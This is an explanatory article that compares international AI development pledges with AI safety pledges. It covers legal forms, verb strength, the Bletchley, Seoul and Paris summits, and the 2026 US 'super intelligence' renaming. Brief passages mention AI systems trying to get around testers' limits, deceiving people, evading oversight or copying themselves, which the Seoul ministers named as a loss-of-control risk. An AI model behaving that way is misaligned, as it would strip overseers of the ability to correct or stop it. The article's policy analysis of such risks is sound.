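# International agreements to advance AI development and how they compare with AI safety pledges

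## What does it mean for a state to commit to advancing AI?

International agreements to advance artificial intelligence (AI) are joint texts in which governments promise to fund the technology, build the infrastructure it runs on, spread its use or limit its regulation. Governments have issued such texts since 2018. Several important texts on AI appeared in the autumn of 2026: the G20's Carolina Principles, the Kyoto Vision, the San Francisco Declaration and the Paris Declaration on AI safety and security. As the last title suggests, states also sign texts about the dangers of AI, and many documents cover both its advancement and its dangers.

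A development pledge is a joint text, or a clause in one, in which states promise to fund, build, spread or deregulate AI. A safety pledge is a text or clause in which states or companies promise to find, measure, report or limit AI's risks. Because one document can contain both, it helps to classify individual clauses as well as whole documents. How much a pledge is worth depends a good deal on its legal form and the verb it uses, and news reports usually leave out both.

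### Legal forms

Under international law, a treaty binds the states that have consented to it. To consent, a state usually has a representative sign the treaty and later ratifies it, often after a vote in its parliament. The main AI example is the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI, which opened for signature in 2024 and concerns human rights, democracy and the rule of law. *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026) mentions that Europe ratified a treaty in May 2026, presumably this one.

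Most AI pledges are political declarations, which governments endorse publicly without taking on any duty under international law. A government that ignores one cannot be taken to court over it, but it faces embarrassment and loses some credibility with the other signatories. Governments join by name, so the list of those that did not join is often as informative as the text.

A group issues a ministerial consensus statement in the name of all its members only if none of them objects, so any one of them can block any sentence. The G20, a forum of large economies, issued such a statement, *The Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies* (2026), at Chapel Hill in September 2026. It covers new technologies in general and never mentions AI by name. The ministers wrote that the principles "should be applied in a flexible manner", with allowance for each member's laws and circumstances. Such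 wording allows governments that disagree to reach consensus.

States can also sign a memorandum of understanding, which is usually a short, non-binding working agreement between two governments or ministries. At their Washington summit in September 2026, for instance, the United States and China agreed that their militaries would conclude one on crisis communication, according to People's Daily's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026).

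A document's title does not settle which of these forms it has. In 1994 the International Court of Justice ruled that the signed minutes of a meeting between the foreign ministers of Qatar and Bahrain were a binding agreement. Bahrain's minister said he had never meant to conclude one, but the judges relied on the wording. Politicians also use "binding" loosely. In September 2026 US President Donald Trump praised technology executives for signing a "morally binding" pact to regulate themselves, according to Political Wire's *Trump Signs Order Renaming AI to 'Super Intelligence'* (2026), which cited the trade paper Deadline. A pact that is only morally binding gives no government a legal claim against anyone.

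### The ladder of verbs

Diplomatic texts usually begin with what the signatories believe or recognise, followed by operative clauses, which set out what they will do. The verbs in both parts range from weak to strong, roughly as follows.

| Verb | What the signatory gives | A real example |
|---|---|---|
| recognise | An opinion | Trump and Chinese President Xi Jinping "recognize the positive role" of their trade consultations (People's Daily) |
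| encourage | Approval of something that others may do | G20 ministers would encourage "blended financing mechanisms", which mix public and private money |
| aim to | An intention, which failure does not break | "We aim to" invest in basic research (G20) |
| agree to | A joint decision on a particular step | China and the US "agree to establish a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" (People's Daily) |
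| commit to | A promise by which others may judge the signatory | NATO members in 2025 "commit to invest 5% of GDP annually" in defence and security |
| shall | A legal duty, if the text is a treaty | "Each Party shall adopt or maintain measures" to protect human rights (Council of Europe convention on AI) |

Britain's Foreign Office advises its officials to write "shall" in treaties and "will" in memoranda of understanding, so that nobody mistakes one for the other.

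An agreement can also weaken its promises by combining weak verbs. All 24 points of the Carolina Principles are introduced by the words "We aim to", so a minister who supports the point on blended finance only aims to encourage it, which is much weaker than agreeing to fund it. Neither "shall" nor "commit" appears as a verb in the text, and the qualifier "where appropriate", which weakens the promises further, appears four times.

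A strong verb shows how firmly a state has promised something, but not how much it has promised. For example, the Council of Europe convention requires states to "adopt or maintain" measures, so a state that believes its existing laws are good enough can comply without changing them.

### Four parts of a full commitment

A commitment that outsiders can hold a government to has an actor, an action, a deadline or measure, and a check. The actor must have the power to carry out the action, and the action must be specific enough that two honest observers would agree on whether it happened. A deadline or number prevents the signatory from claiming indefinitely that it is making progress. The check is a report, review or inspection that must show whether the signatory met the commitment.

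NATO's defence pledge has all four. Members promised to spend a share of national income by 2035, agreed to submit annual plans, and set a review for 2029. Governments can be this specific in domestic policy too. In January 2025, Trump ordered three named officials to "develop and submit to the President an action plan" on AI (Federal Register, 2025). The order gave them 180 days, according to its text on CounselStack, an online edition of US law. The White House published the plan that July.

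The first point of the Carolina Principles, in which the ministers aim to "invest in and promote foundational research" to attract private investment, has at most two of the four parts, an actor and an action. The actor is the ministers "who assembled in Chapel Hill", although in most of their countries a legislature votes on the research budget. Investing in research is a real action, but the clause sets no sum, share of national income or date, and a government that halved its research spending would still be investing in research. The clause also doesn't require anyone to report to anyone.

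The AI item in China's list of summit outcomes is more specific. It provides for a dialogue between two governments, with the next exchange in November 2026. It includes no formal check, but outsiders can at least see whether the meeting takes place.

A clause that fails this test gives no one grounds for saying, a few years later, that the signatory broke its word. It can still be useful, for instance to a science minister who wants an argument for a budget negotiation.

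### Five things that "advancing AI" can mean

The phrase "advancing AI" covers at least five policies, and they differ in who pays and who gains.

The oldest policy for advancing AI is funding research, through grants, prizes or mixed public and private finance. It depends on whoever controls the budget. A second policy is widening access to data and to compute (the chips and data centres on which developers train and run AI). This may help a country with good scientists but few data centres more than any grant would. The G20 ministers come close to this policy when they offer to support "research, technology, and data infrastructure" for institutions, researchers and companies.

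Governments can also try to spread the use of AI that already exists. The means in the Carolina Principles include digital literacy programmes, technical training and public procurement, where the state acts as an early customer. This kind of advancement puts existing models into more hospitals, schools and offices, but it need not directly make the best models more capable.

Restraining regulation costs a treasury the least of the five commitments. In the June 2026 executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, Trump credited American leadership in AI partly to a refusal to stifle innovation with "overly burdensome regulation". The G20 ministers are milder, aiming to confine new rules to problems that existing law cannot adequately address, and to consider the "opportunity cost of delayed or forgone adoption" when they weigh a regulation. They also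 favour regulatory sandboxes, which are supervised trials in which an authority suspends some of its rules. A promise to restrain regulation may require a government only to refrain from something, which makes it easy to keep. It is also hard to verify, because it is hard to know whether a regulation would have been written without the pledge.

The fifth policy is securing supply chains, from minerals to finished chips. The US State Department runs an initiative for this called Pax Silica. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) describes it as an economic security effort to strengthen the global AI supply chain.

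These policies can conflict. A government that restricts chip exports to protect its supply chain reduces others' access to compute, and both the government and its critics may say they are advancing AI. So when a group of states endorses "AI development" without saying which kind, its members may well have agreed to different things.

### What safety pledges ask for

Four requests recur in safety pledges. The first is evaluation, a structured test of what a model can do and how it behaves, for example whether it can help a novice make a dangerous pathogen or whether it tries to get around limits set by the testers. The second is disclosure, which means publishing the test results or the developer's safety plans, or at least giving them to a government. The third is a risk threshold, a level of danger, fixed in advance, at which a developer promises to add safeguards or stop. The fourth is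 incident reporting, which means telling an authority or another government when something has gone wrong.

The requests depend on one another. A threshold is useless without an evaluation that can show when a model has crossed it. Outsiders use disclosure to check a signatory's other promises, so a safety pledge that includes disclosure provides part of the means of checking it. Incident reporting needs a shared definition of an incident. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, points out that it is unclear which incidents would justify using the channel that the US and China agreed to open, and what each side would have to tell the other.

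A government can carry out most development pledges itself, for example by funding research or buying software. If it promises evaluation or disclosure, it often has to persuade or compel private companies to do the work, because the models that most worry safety specialists belong largely to them. This is one reason companies sign safety pledges of their own.

Many of these pledges apply only to frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. A model may therefore fall outside a pledge once newer models surpass it, even though it is as dangerous as before. A text that defines its scope by a stated level of ability, or by the amount of compute used in training, avoids this problem but needs revision as the technology changes. One danger such texts address is loss of control, a situation in which people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system.

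### How "super intelligence" became an official term

Researchers and companies have long used "superintelligence", written as one word, to mean a hypothetical AI that exceeds human ability in most fields. Since September 2026, the US government has used "super intelligence", written as two words and often capitalized, to mean AI of any kind.

Trump's order of June 2026 still had "Artificial Intelligence" in its title. By September he was facing protests over data centres, worries about jobs, and warnings from researchers at the AI companies Anthropic and OpenAI, and he began asking his followers on social media for a better name. Walker (2026) reports in *Trump wants to rebrand AI as "super intelligence"* that "superior intelligence" won at least one poll. On 22 September Trump told the United Nations General Assembly that the word "artificial" makes the technology "sound fake", and that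 all US documents, "and hopefully the world's", would switch to a new name. He linked the name to his AI policy: "We're going to encourage it, not rein it in." Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* that "super intelligence" received 65% of more than 50,000 votes in a later poll.

Xi arrived in Washington the day after the speech. When the visit ended, the White House announced that the two sides had agreed to call the technology super intelligence, or SI. Berkowitz and CBS News, in *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, both reported this as the American account. China's account differs. The White House sentence that IANS quotes in *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) describes the two countries setting up a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits. People's Daily has a nearly identical sentence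 but calls it an "AI Dialogue", and none of the eight outcomes on the Chinese list concerns the name.

When reporters asked the Chinese foreign ministry about the discrepancy, a spokesperson replied that China "respects their choice of the term" and that the parties could talk further "to seek consensus", according to Xinhua's *China respects U.S. choice on what term to use for artificial intelligence* (2026). The reference to seeking consensus suggests that the parties had not yet agreed on the term. Most likely, Washington uses it and Beijing does not object.

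On 29 September Trump signed an executive order requiring federal agencies to use the term "super intelligence" in their letters, websites, reports and policy documents; the White House issued a *Fact Sheet* (2026) the same day. Existing rules, contracts and grants are exempt, Stanciuc notes, and the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, has 60 days to draft a new legal definition for Congress. In the meantime, the order uses US law's existing definition of artificial intelligence, which covers any "machine-based system" that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions in pursuit of objectives that people have set, including an ordinary spam filter.

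Even the US government still uses both terms. Giella found in December that the State Department's web page on Pax Silica presents it as a flagship effort on "Super Intelligence" and then uses "AI" four times. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, has ordered state agencies to keep the old term. Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman from California, expects Congress to reserve "SI" for frontier language models that have reached superintelligence or are close to it, which would restore something like the older meaning.

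An official commitment to advance "super intelligence" may therefore cover weather forecasting, tutoring software or protein models, and need not cover machines that outthink people. Senator Bernie Sanders meant such hypothetical machines when he recently called for a ban on superintelligence. A reader who applied the executive order's definition would wrongly conclude that he wants to ban ordinary software such as spam filters. The capitals and the space between the words are a clue to which meaning is intended, but a definition in the text, if there is one, is much more reliable.

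## What did the first AI pledges ask of states, from 2018 to 2024?

Governments started by promising to promote AI. The joint texts they signed between 2018 and 2020 deal mostly with research money, data and the spread of the technology. The harms they mention, such as lost jobs, unfair decisions and breaches of privacy, were already familiar from older software. In 2023, large groups of governments first signed texts about the risk that AI might help someone make a biological weapon or escape human control. They also promised to promote AI in those texts, sometimes in firmer language than they used for the dangers.

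### Europe's declaration of 2018

Twenty-five European governments signed the declaration *Cooperation on Artificial Intelligence* (2018) in Brussels on 10 April 2018. All but Norway belonged to the European Union (EU), and the four remaining EU members joined later that year. Most of those who signed were junior ministers, diplomats and officials. The deputy prime minister signed for Slovenia, but a ministry director general signed for Belgium and the government's chief information officer signed for Estonia.

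The governments agreed to do fourteen things, nine of which concern research, funding, public data or the use of AI by firms and public offices. For instance, they agreed to help set up "Digital Innovation Hubs", which advise companies on new technology, and to share their experience of buying AI for government. They also agreed to "consider the allocation" of research and innovation funds to AI "as a matter of priority", which did not commit them to spending anything.

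Another four points concern ethics, trustworthiness, harm and jobs. The governments promised to "ensure that humans remain at the centre" of AI and to prevent harmful applications. Those verbs are much stronger than "consider", but the governments did not define a harmful application, and they agreed only to exchange views on legal and ethical frameworks. They attached the EU's values of fundamental rights, privacy, transparency and accountability to these points.

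The signatories used the word "commit" once, for "a regular assessment" of their progress, and did not say who would carry it out or when. The European Commission, the EU's executive, gave a definite sum two weeks later, when it proposed to spend €1.5 billion on AI research from 2018 to 2020. The Commission had announced its plan before the governments signed, so the money would probably have come without the declaration.

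### The OECD and G20 principles

The next text, the *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), had far more influence. It came from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich democracies that compares and coordinates economic policy, whose ministers adopted it on 22 May 2019. More than fifty experts from governments, companies, trade unions and universities had worked on the ideas over four meetings. Six non-members joined the OECD's 36 members, making 42 countries in all, the total reported in AIhub's *Forty-two countries adopt new OECD principles on artificial intelligence* (2019).

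One half of the Recommendation sets out five principles for "AI actors", meaning anyone who develops, deploys or operates AI. Their systems should serve inclusive growth, respect human rights and democratic values, be explainable and open to challenge, and work safely, and the actors should be accountable for the results. The other half advises governments to invest in research, widen access to data and digital infrastructure, adapt regulation to encourage innovation, train and support workers, and cooperate with other countries.

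So the principles gave companies most of the responsibility for safety and governments most of the responsibility for promoting AI. Under the safety principle, systems should not "pose unreasonable safety risk" in normal use or foreseeable misuse, but governments are not asked to test them. The funding clause, like the European one, says governments "should consider long-term public investment" and encourage private investment.

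The preamble also explains why a text about promoting AI contains so many values. The ministers regarded trust as a key factor in whether people would adopt AI, and they hoped to turn trustworthiness into "a competitive parameter in the global marketplace". On this reasoning, safeguards would help sell the technology, so governments could endorse both development and protection without saying which should take priority when they conflict.

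An OECD recommendation is not legally binding, although the OECD expects those who adhere to it to do their best to follow it. The ministers instructed a committee to report on the implementation of the AI recommendation after five years. The committee's 2024 report led the ministers to revise the text that May. Among other changes, they added that people should be able to override, repair or safely shut down a system that risks causing undue harm. In 2019 they had asked more vaguely for safeguards such as "capacity for human determination".

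The OECD's 2019 definition of an AI system has lasted longer than its original principles. Congress put nearly the same words into US law in the National AI Initiative Act of 2020, and Trump's order on "super intelligence" now relies on them. The OECD changed its own definition in 2023 to cover systems that generate content and systems with implicit objectives.

In June 2019 the G20 ministers for trade and the digital economy, meeting in Tsukuba, Japan, reused the OECD's text as the G20 AI Principles (G20, 2019). This brought in China, Russia, India and Saudi Arabia, among others. The ministers called the principles "non-binding". They said they "support" the principles for AI actors but only "take note of" the recommendations to governments, a phrase diplomats use to acknowledge a text without endorsing it.

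The G20 did not object to promoting AI. In the same statement, the ministers promised to "endeavor" to provide a good environment for innovation and investment, particularly for small firms, and said they would "look to remove barriers to innovation". They may simply have disliked taking policy advice from an organisation that several of them did not belong to. A year later, the G20's digital ministers dropped the distinction and supported both halves. They also said they "each commit to advance" the principles, though "in accordance with national priorities", according to the text Eye of Riyadh reproduced in *G20 digital economy ministers agree to realize digital technologies*.

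### The American and British declaration of 2020

On 25 September 2020, the United States and Britain signed the *Declaration of the United States of America and the United Kingdom* (2020) on cooperation in AI research and development. Michael Kratsios, then the US chief technology officer, signed for the United States. He is now drafting the legal definition of "super intelligence".

Every promise in the declaration is worded as something the two governments "intend" to do. They intend to take stock of their existing scientific cooperation, recommend priorities for more, coordinate some of their research programmes and open a dialogue between governments. The declaration includes no funding figure, deadline or new institution. It mentions exchanging information about regulation to "remove barriers to innovation whilst commanding public confidence".

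The signatories worried mainly about what other governments might do with AI, and wanted to protect against its use "in the service of authoritarianism and repression". They did not discuss whether their own laboratories might build something dangerous by accident. Cooperation on AI development was already a matter for allies, which became important when Britain had to decide whether to invite China to a safety summit.

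### The Hiroshima process

The American company OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and by the following spring some of the people who built such systems were publicly warning that AI might cause human extinction. The G7, a group of seven large democracies in which the EU also takes part, opened talks on advanced AI at its Hiroshima summit in May 2023. The National Law Review's *G7 Leaders Agree on Guiding Principles and Code of Conduct* (2023) describes the talks' aim as global "guardrails" for these systems.

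On 30 October 2023 the leaders published eleven guiding principles and a longer voluntary code of conduct, both addressed to organisations that develop advanced AI. The code lists risks missing from the texts of 2018 to 2020: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, offensive hacking, and models that copy themselves or train other models. It asks developers to look for such risks before and after release, including through independent external testing, and to report publicly on what their systems can and cannot do.

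The accompanying statement orders its topics more like the earlier texts. The G7 leaders (2023) first stressed AI's "innovative opportunities and transformative potential" and then "also" recognised the need to manage risks. One of the eleven principles is that developers should prioritise AI that could help with problems such as climate change and disease.

The leaders asked little of their own governments. They called on companies to commit to the code and instructed their ministers to complete a wider policy framework by the end of the year, which the ministers did. The code is voluntary and had no means of checking compliance until February 2025, when the OECD opened a reporting scheme, also voluntary, in which companies can describe how they apply it.

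### The Bletchley Declaration

Two days after the G7 statement, Britain hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, where 28 countries and the EU agreed to *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). The countries included the United States, China, India, Brazil, Saudi Arabia, Nigeria and most of the large European states. New Zealand joined a year later.

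The declaration singles out frontier AI, the most capable models, in which the signatories saw a "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional". They distinguished misuse by people from "unintended issues of control", in which a system does not do what its makers intended, and were especially concerned about cybersecurity, biotechnology and disinformation. One reason they gave for urgency was that nobody fully understood what these models could do, which made the risks hard to predict.

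The governments' promises were much milder than their warnings. They resolved to work together, to support a network of scientific research on frontier AI safety, to keep up a global dialogue, and to "identify, understand and as appropriate act" on frontier AI risks. Each government would build its own policies, which they accepted might differ with national circumstances. The only commitment with a date was to meet again in 2024.

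The signatories also said that countries "should consider the importance of a pro-innovation and proportionate" approach to regulation, and they welcomed policies to help developing countries build up their own AI capacity. According to the UK Government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023), Britain, Canada, the United States, the Gates Foundation and others announced £80 million at the summit to support AI projects across Africa.

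In the declaration, governments affirm that developers have a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety, including through testing, and "encourage" them to be open about their plans for managing harmful capabilities. It does not require developers to submit models to anyone. Some accounts make it sound tougher. CSIS's *The AI Seoul Summit*, a briefing from a Washington research institute, describes it as calling on developers to submit frontier models for safety testing.

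A smaller group agreed on the testing plan a day later. In the UK Government's *Safety Testing* (2023), ten countries, the EU and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, agreed that it was important to evaluate new models before and after release. The governments recognised "their increasing role" in making sure external evaluations happen, and planned to invest in the ability to carry them out "depending on their circumstances". The British chair described this as an agreement on "state-led testing of the next generation of models before they are released". That description goes further than the statement, which does not specify who would test which model or what would happen if a model failed.

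According to the chair's summary, some participants suggested that governments go further and give voluntary commitments legal force, presume powerful models dangerous until their makers prove them safe, and test models early in training. The summary also mentions an "infallible off-switch" for AI in critical infrastructure. The participants left all of this to later summits.

### The Seoul Declaration and the ministers' statement

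South Korea and Britain jointly hosted the second summit in May 2024, partly online and partly in Seoul. They widened the agenda from safety to "safety, innovation and inclusivity". The summit produced several texts with similar names but different signatories.

On 21 May the leaders of ten countries and the EU adopted the *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (2024). The countries were Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States, the same ten that had joined the testing statement at Bletchley. The leaders called safety, innovation and inclusivity "inter-related goals" and advocated policies that "foster safe, innovative and inclusive AI ecosystems". They referred to a "broad range of risks" without naming a particular catastrophe. On safety, they supported creating research institutes and said they would "strive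 to promote" cooperation between them.

The next day, ministers from 27 countries and the EU issued a longer and much more specific text, the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024). They described two severe risks. A model might "meaningfully assist" terrorists or other non-state groups in acquiring chemical or biological weapons, or it might evade human oversight by getting round safeguards, deceiving people or copying itself without permission. The ministers treated the second risk, loss of control, as something governments should measure.

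The ministers planned to work with companies and researchers to identify the thresholds at which such risks become severe, "with the ambition of developing proposals" before the next summit, in France. This was one of the most definite statements governments made about frontier AI in these years, because it had an actor, an action and a deadline. But an ambition to develop proposals is a weak commitment, and the ministers included no way to check progress.

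The ministers used their strongest wording, "We are committed", four times in the statement, but never in the part on safety. They are committed to helping small firms and universities get access to AI resources, to making such resources more available to researchers, to promoting AI education, and to "supporting and promoting advancements in AI technologies". On safety they recognise, acknowledge, encourage and plan. The safety clauses are more detailed, and one has a deadline, so the difference in wording doesn't show that the ministers cared more about development. The likelier explanation is that a commitment to promote AI education carries no risk for a minister, whereas a commitment to measure dangerous capabilities might one day oblige a government to confront a powerful company.

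### What companies promised at Seoul

Sixteen companies made firmer promises than the ministers. The UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) lists the large American developers along with Mistral AI of France, Samsung and Naver of South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute of the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu.ai of China. More joined later, according to a UK Government update from February 2025.

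The companies promised that before the French summit they would publish a safety framework on severe risks. Under the framework, a company assesses its models before releasing them and, "as appropriate", during training. It sets thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable and explains how it will keep risks below them, for example by changing a model's behaviour or protecting its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. If it cannot keep risks below the thresholds, the company will "not develop or deploy a model or system at all".

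No government had said anything like that last promise in a joint text, and a company that kept it could lose a lot of money. The commitments also meet most of the criteria for a full pledge. The companies have the power to carry them out, and the commitments set specific actions and a deadline, though several companies missed it.

Verification is the weak part, because each company chooses its own thresholds, assesses its own models and decides whether its safeguards are good enough. Companies are meant to define thresholds "with input from trusted actors", including governments where appropriate, but those actors have no veto. A company may change its approach if it publicly explains why, and it may withhold information that would reveal too much about its business. Outsiders can therefore tell whether a company has a framework far more easily than whether the company follows it.

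The companies also promised to build and deploy frontier AI "to help address the world's greatest challenges". They would probably have done much of that anyway as part of their normal business.

### China at Bletchley and Seoul

Britain's decision to invite China to Bletchley was controversial at home. Liz Truss, a former prime minister from the governing party, wrote to her successor Rishi Sunak to ask him to reconsider, according to Chatham House's *Balancing China's role in the UK's AI agenda* (2023). She wanted Britain to work with its allies. In a speech quoted in *UK insists on inviting China to AI get-together*, Sunak answered that there could be "no serious strategy for AI" without at least trying to engage all the leading AI powers.

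A British minister then distinguished cooperation on safety from cooperation on development. He said in City AM's *UK minister* that the summit was about safety and not about "taking AI forward technologically", which Britain would not want to share "with anybody but our allies". On this view, a government can discuss the dangers of AI with a rival because a disaster would hurt both, whereas help with development makes the rival stronger. The two are harder to separate in practice, because tests that reveal what a model can do may also help its developer improve it.

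Relations between Britain and China were improving. Britain's foreign secretary had visited Beijing in August, the first to do so in five years, and China accepted the invitation in late October, according to the Reuters reporters Chen and Goh. It sent Wu Zhaohui, a vice-minister of science and technology. On the first day, he told the summit that Beijing was ready to do more to help build an international "governance framework", according to the South China Morning Post's *China, US and EU agree to work together on artificial intelligence safety* (2023).

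The declaration's wording made it easy for China to join. It promises cooperation through existing international bodies, leaves each country to set its own policies, supports developing countries and does not mention democracy. That omission probably mattered less than it might seem, because China had already accepted a reference to "democratic values" in the G20 principles. More important, it did not require China to open any model or laboratory to inspection.

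China's inclusion was limited. According to *China took part in leaders AI meeting* (2023), Britain did not list China among the "like-minded" participants on the second day, and China was missing from the group photograph, although Beijing said that Wu had attended a ministerial meeting. China is also absent from that day's testing statement. Similarly, CSIS reports that the hosts at Seoul invited China only to the ministers' meeting.

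| Text | Who joined | China |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, 1 November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | Joined |
| Statement on safety testing, 2 November 2023 | 10 countries, the EU and 10 companies | Not listed |
| Seoul Declaration, 21 May 2024 | 10 countries and the EU | Not invited to the leaders' session |
| Frontier AI Safety Commitments, 21 May 2024 | 16 companies | Zhipu.ai joined |
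| Seoul Ministerial Statement, 22 May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU | Attended but did not join |

It is therefore misleading to say that China refused to sign the Seoul Declaration, which it had no chance to sign. China did take part in the ministers' talks but did not sign their statement, as both MLex's *Nations commit to defining severe AI risk thresholds at Seoul summit* (2024) and The Independent reported. Brazil and Ireland, which had joined at Bletchley, are also missing from the ministers' list, although the EU's signature arguably covers Ireland.

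One plausible reason for China's absence is that the Seoul ministers went further than those at Bletchley. They recognised a role for governments in promoting credible external evaluations of models developed on their territory, and planned to share testing data through safety institutes, which China did not have at the time. Indifference to the dangers is a less convincing explanation. *How the UK Should Engage China at AI's Frontier* (Singer, 2024) notes that Chinese leaders kept praising Bletchley, and that Premier Li Qiang and Foreign Minister Wang Yi called for measures to prevent a loss of human control.

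### The safety institutes

The most durable result of the two summits was a new kind of government-backed organisation, the AI safety institute, whose staff evaluate advanced models and study how to make them safer. Without such specialists, a government has to rely on what companies report about their own products.

Britain launched the first AI safety institute at the Bletchley summit. Its first task was to build an evaluation process in time for the models due in 2024. The United States announced its own institute there too. By May 2024, CSIS reports, Japan, South Korea and Canada had said they would follow, while the EU planned to give the same work to its AI Office, which also helps enforce the EU's AI law.

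At Seoul, the ten countries and the EU annexed the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024) to their declaration. It expresses a "shared ambition to develop an international network" of these bodies. Members' steps "may include" exchanging information about models, monitoring incidents and designing evaluations together, but this wording does not commit them to any particular one.

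The network held its first meeting in San Francisco in November 2024, with Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States as members. Kenya had not signed the statement of intent, while Germany and Italy had signed it but did not become members in their own right. The statement used some of the weakest verbs of the period, but it led to one of the period's few lasting institutions. It probably helped that several governments had already funded and staffed their institutes and needed partners more than pledges.

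### The Council of Europe's treaty

The texts described so far are voluntary, but the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence is a treaty. It was drawn up by the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states that is separate from the EU. The United States, Canada, Japan, Israel and other non-members took part in the negotiations, but China did not. The Bletchley chair's summary had welcomed these negotiations. When the convention opened for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024, the United States, Britain, the EU, Israel, Norway, Iceland, Andorra, Georgia, Moldova and San Marino signed it.

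Each party to the convention must have measures to identify, assess, prevent and mitigate the risks that AI poses to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It must ensure that people whose rights an AI system has seriously affected can complain and obtain a remedy, and it must consider whether to ban certain uses. As a check, parties must report on what they have done, first within two years of joining and then regularly.

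The duties have large gaps. They apply fully to public authorities and to companies acting for them, but each state decides whether to apply the same rules to other private companies or deal with them by "other appropriate measures". The treaty doesn't cover national defence, and parties may exempt activities that protect national security. Most research and development is also exempt until a system is ready for use or its testing could harm people's rights. The convention has no provisions specifically for frontier AI, so a government could comply fully without ever testing whether a model could help someone develop a biological weapon. The Seoul statement identifies that risk but is non-binding.

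The treaty uses weaker language for innovation than for protection. Its duties concern protection, while parties are only "called upon to enable, as appropriate," regulatory sandboxes. At Seoul, ministers had done the opposite, using their strongest verb for development and hedging on safety.

The ten signatures of 2024 did not make the treaty binding. It enters into force about three months after five signatories ratify it, including at least three member states of the Council of Europe. The European ratification that the press reported in May 2026 was most likely the EU's. The EU is not a member of the Council of Europe, so its ratification counts towards the five but not the three.

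## Why did the AI summits turn from risk to opportunity?

At Seoul in May 2024, ministers hoped to have proposals on thresholds for severe AI risk ready before the next summit, in France. Leaders in Paris adopted a text with no such thresholds in February 2025. A year later in New Delhi, governments endorsed a declaration that does not contain the word "safety". The turn began before Donald Trump won the 2024 election. The summits' hosts, and the much larger number of countries they invited, probably mattered at least as much as his return to office.

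### The Paris statement

France called its meeting the AI Action Summit and held it on 10 and 11 February 2025, with India as co-host. Britain had capped its Bletchley summit at 100 people from about 30 countries. CSIS's *France’s AI Action Summit* reports that more than 1,000 people from over 100 countries came to Paris, and it describes President Emmanuel Macron's message as one of optimism rather than risk management.

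The main text was the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet, which is unrelated to the Paris Declaration on AI safety and security of November 2026. The signatories set six priorities:

- wider access to AI, to narrow the gap between rich and poor countries
- AI that is "open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy"
- innovation without excessive concentration of the market
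- good effects on work
- sustainability
- international cooperation on governance

They also agreed to a few concrete steps. CSIS lists a platform and incubator for AI in the public interest, a network of observatories to study AI's effect on jobs, and more discussion of its environmental impact.

The signatories addressed safety in a short passage. They commended the Bletchley and Seoul summits, noted the voluntary commitments made there, and promised to keep working on transparency and on AI's risks to the integrity of information. They did not mention biological weapons or loss of control, the two severe risks that the Seoul ministers had described in detail.

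CSIS counts 61 countries and regional blocs as signatories, while the Law Gazette counts 60 national governments plus the EU and the African Union. China, India, Japan and Canada signed, but the United States and Britain did not.

The delegates had little left to negotiate when they arrived. The Council of the European Union's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), a note to member states dated three days before the summit opened, already described the text as "to be adopted".

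### The money announced beside it

France said it had secured more than €109 billion in investment commitments for the next few years. Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, announced a European total of €200 billion. According to CSIS, a private group of more than 60 companies and investors pledged €150 billion of this, and the Commission's InvestAI initiative would add the other €50 billion. Adamson and Madhani (2025) reported in *JD Vance says AI is ‘on par with the invention of the steam engine’* that the total included €20 billion for "gigafactories", which are very large AI computing centres.

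The summit also launched Current AI, a partnership of governments, foundations and companies that funds AI projects for the public good. It started with about $400 million and hoped to raise $2.5 billion over five years. That target is less than 3% of the sum France announced for its own AI industry.

### Vance's speech and the two refusals

US Vice President JD Vance told the Paris summit that he was there to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, which had been the theme of the first summit in the series. According to Roll Call's transcript, *Remarks* (2025), he said the administration would keep American AI the "gold standard" and other countries' preferred choice, oppose excessive regulation, keep AI free of ideological bias and censorship, and make sure that AI helped American workers. He warned that buying cheap technology from authoritarian regimes meant "chaining your nation to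 an authoritarian master". Vance did not name China, but Hallam (2025), in *US, UK decline to sign Paris AI summit declaration*, took the warning as a reference to it.

Vance's best-known line was that the AI future would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety". The Spectator's *Read: JD Vance’s full speech on AI and the EU* put it at the top of its transcript. Near the end, he said that concerns about safety did not all "go out the window" but that "focus matters", a qualification that attracted less notice.

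The Law Gazette reported that the United States declined to explain why it did not sign, so the speech is the best available evidence of its reasons. CSIS says Washington reportedly disliked the text's emphasis on multilateral cooperation and its references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment. According to PYMNTS, a source close to the organisers said the refusal had been expected.

Britain explained its decision in a letter from a government minister to a member of the House of Lords (Twycross, 2025). The letter said that Britain agreed with much of the declaration and had signed separate agreements on sustainability and cybersecurity at the summit, but that the text lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not sufficiently address "harder questions around national security". The Americans apparently thought the declaration contained too much global governance, while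 the British wanted it to be more specific.

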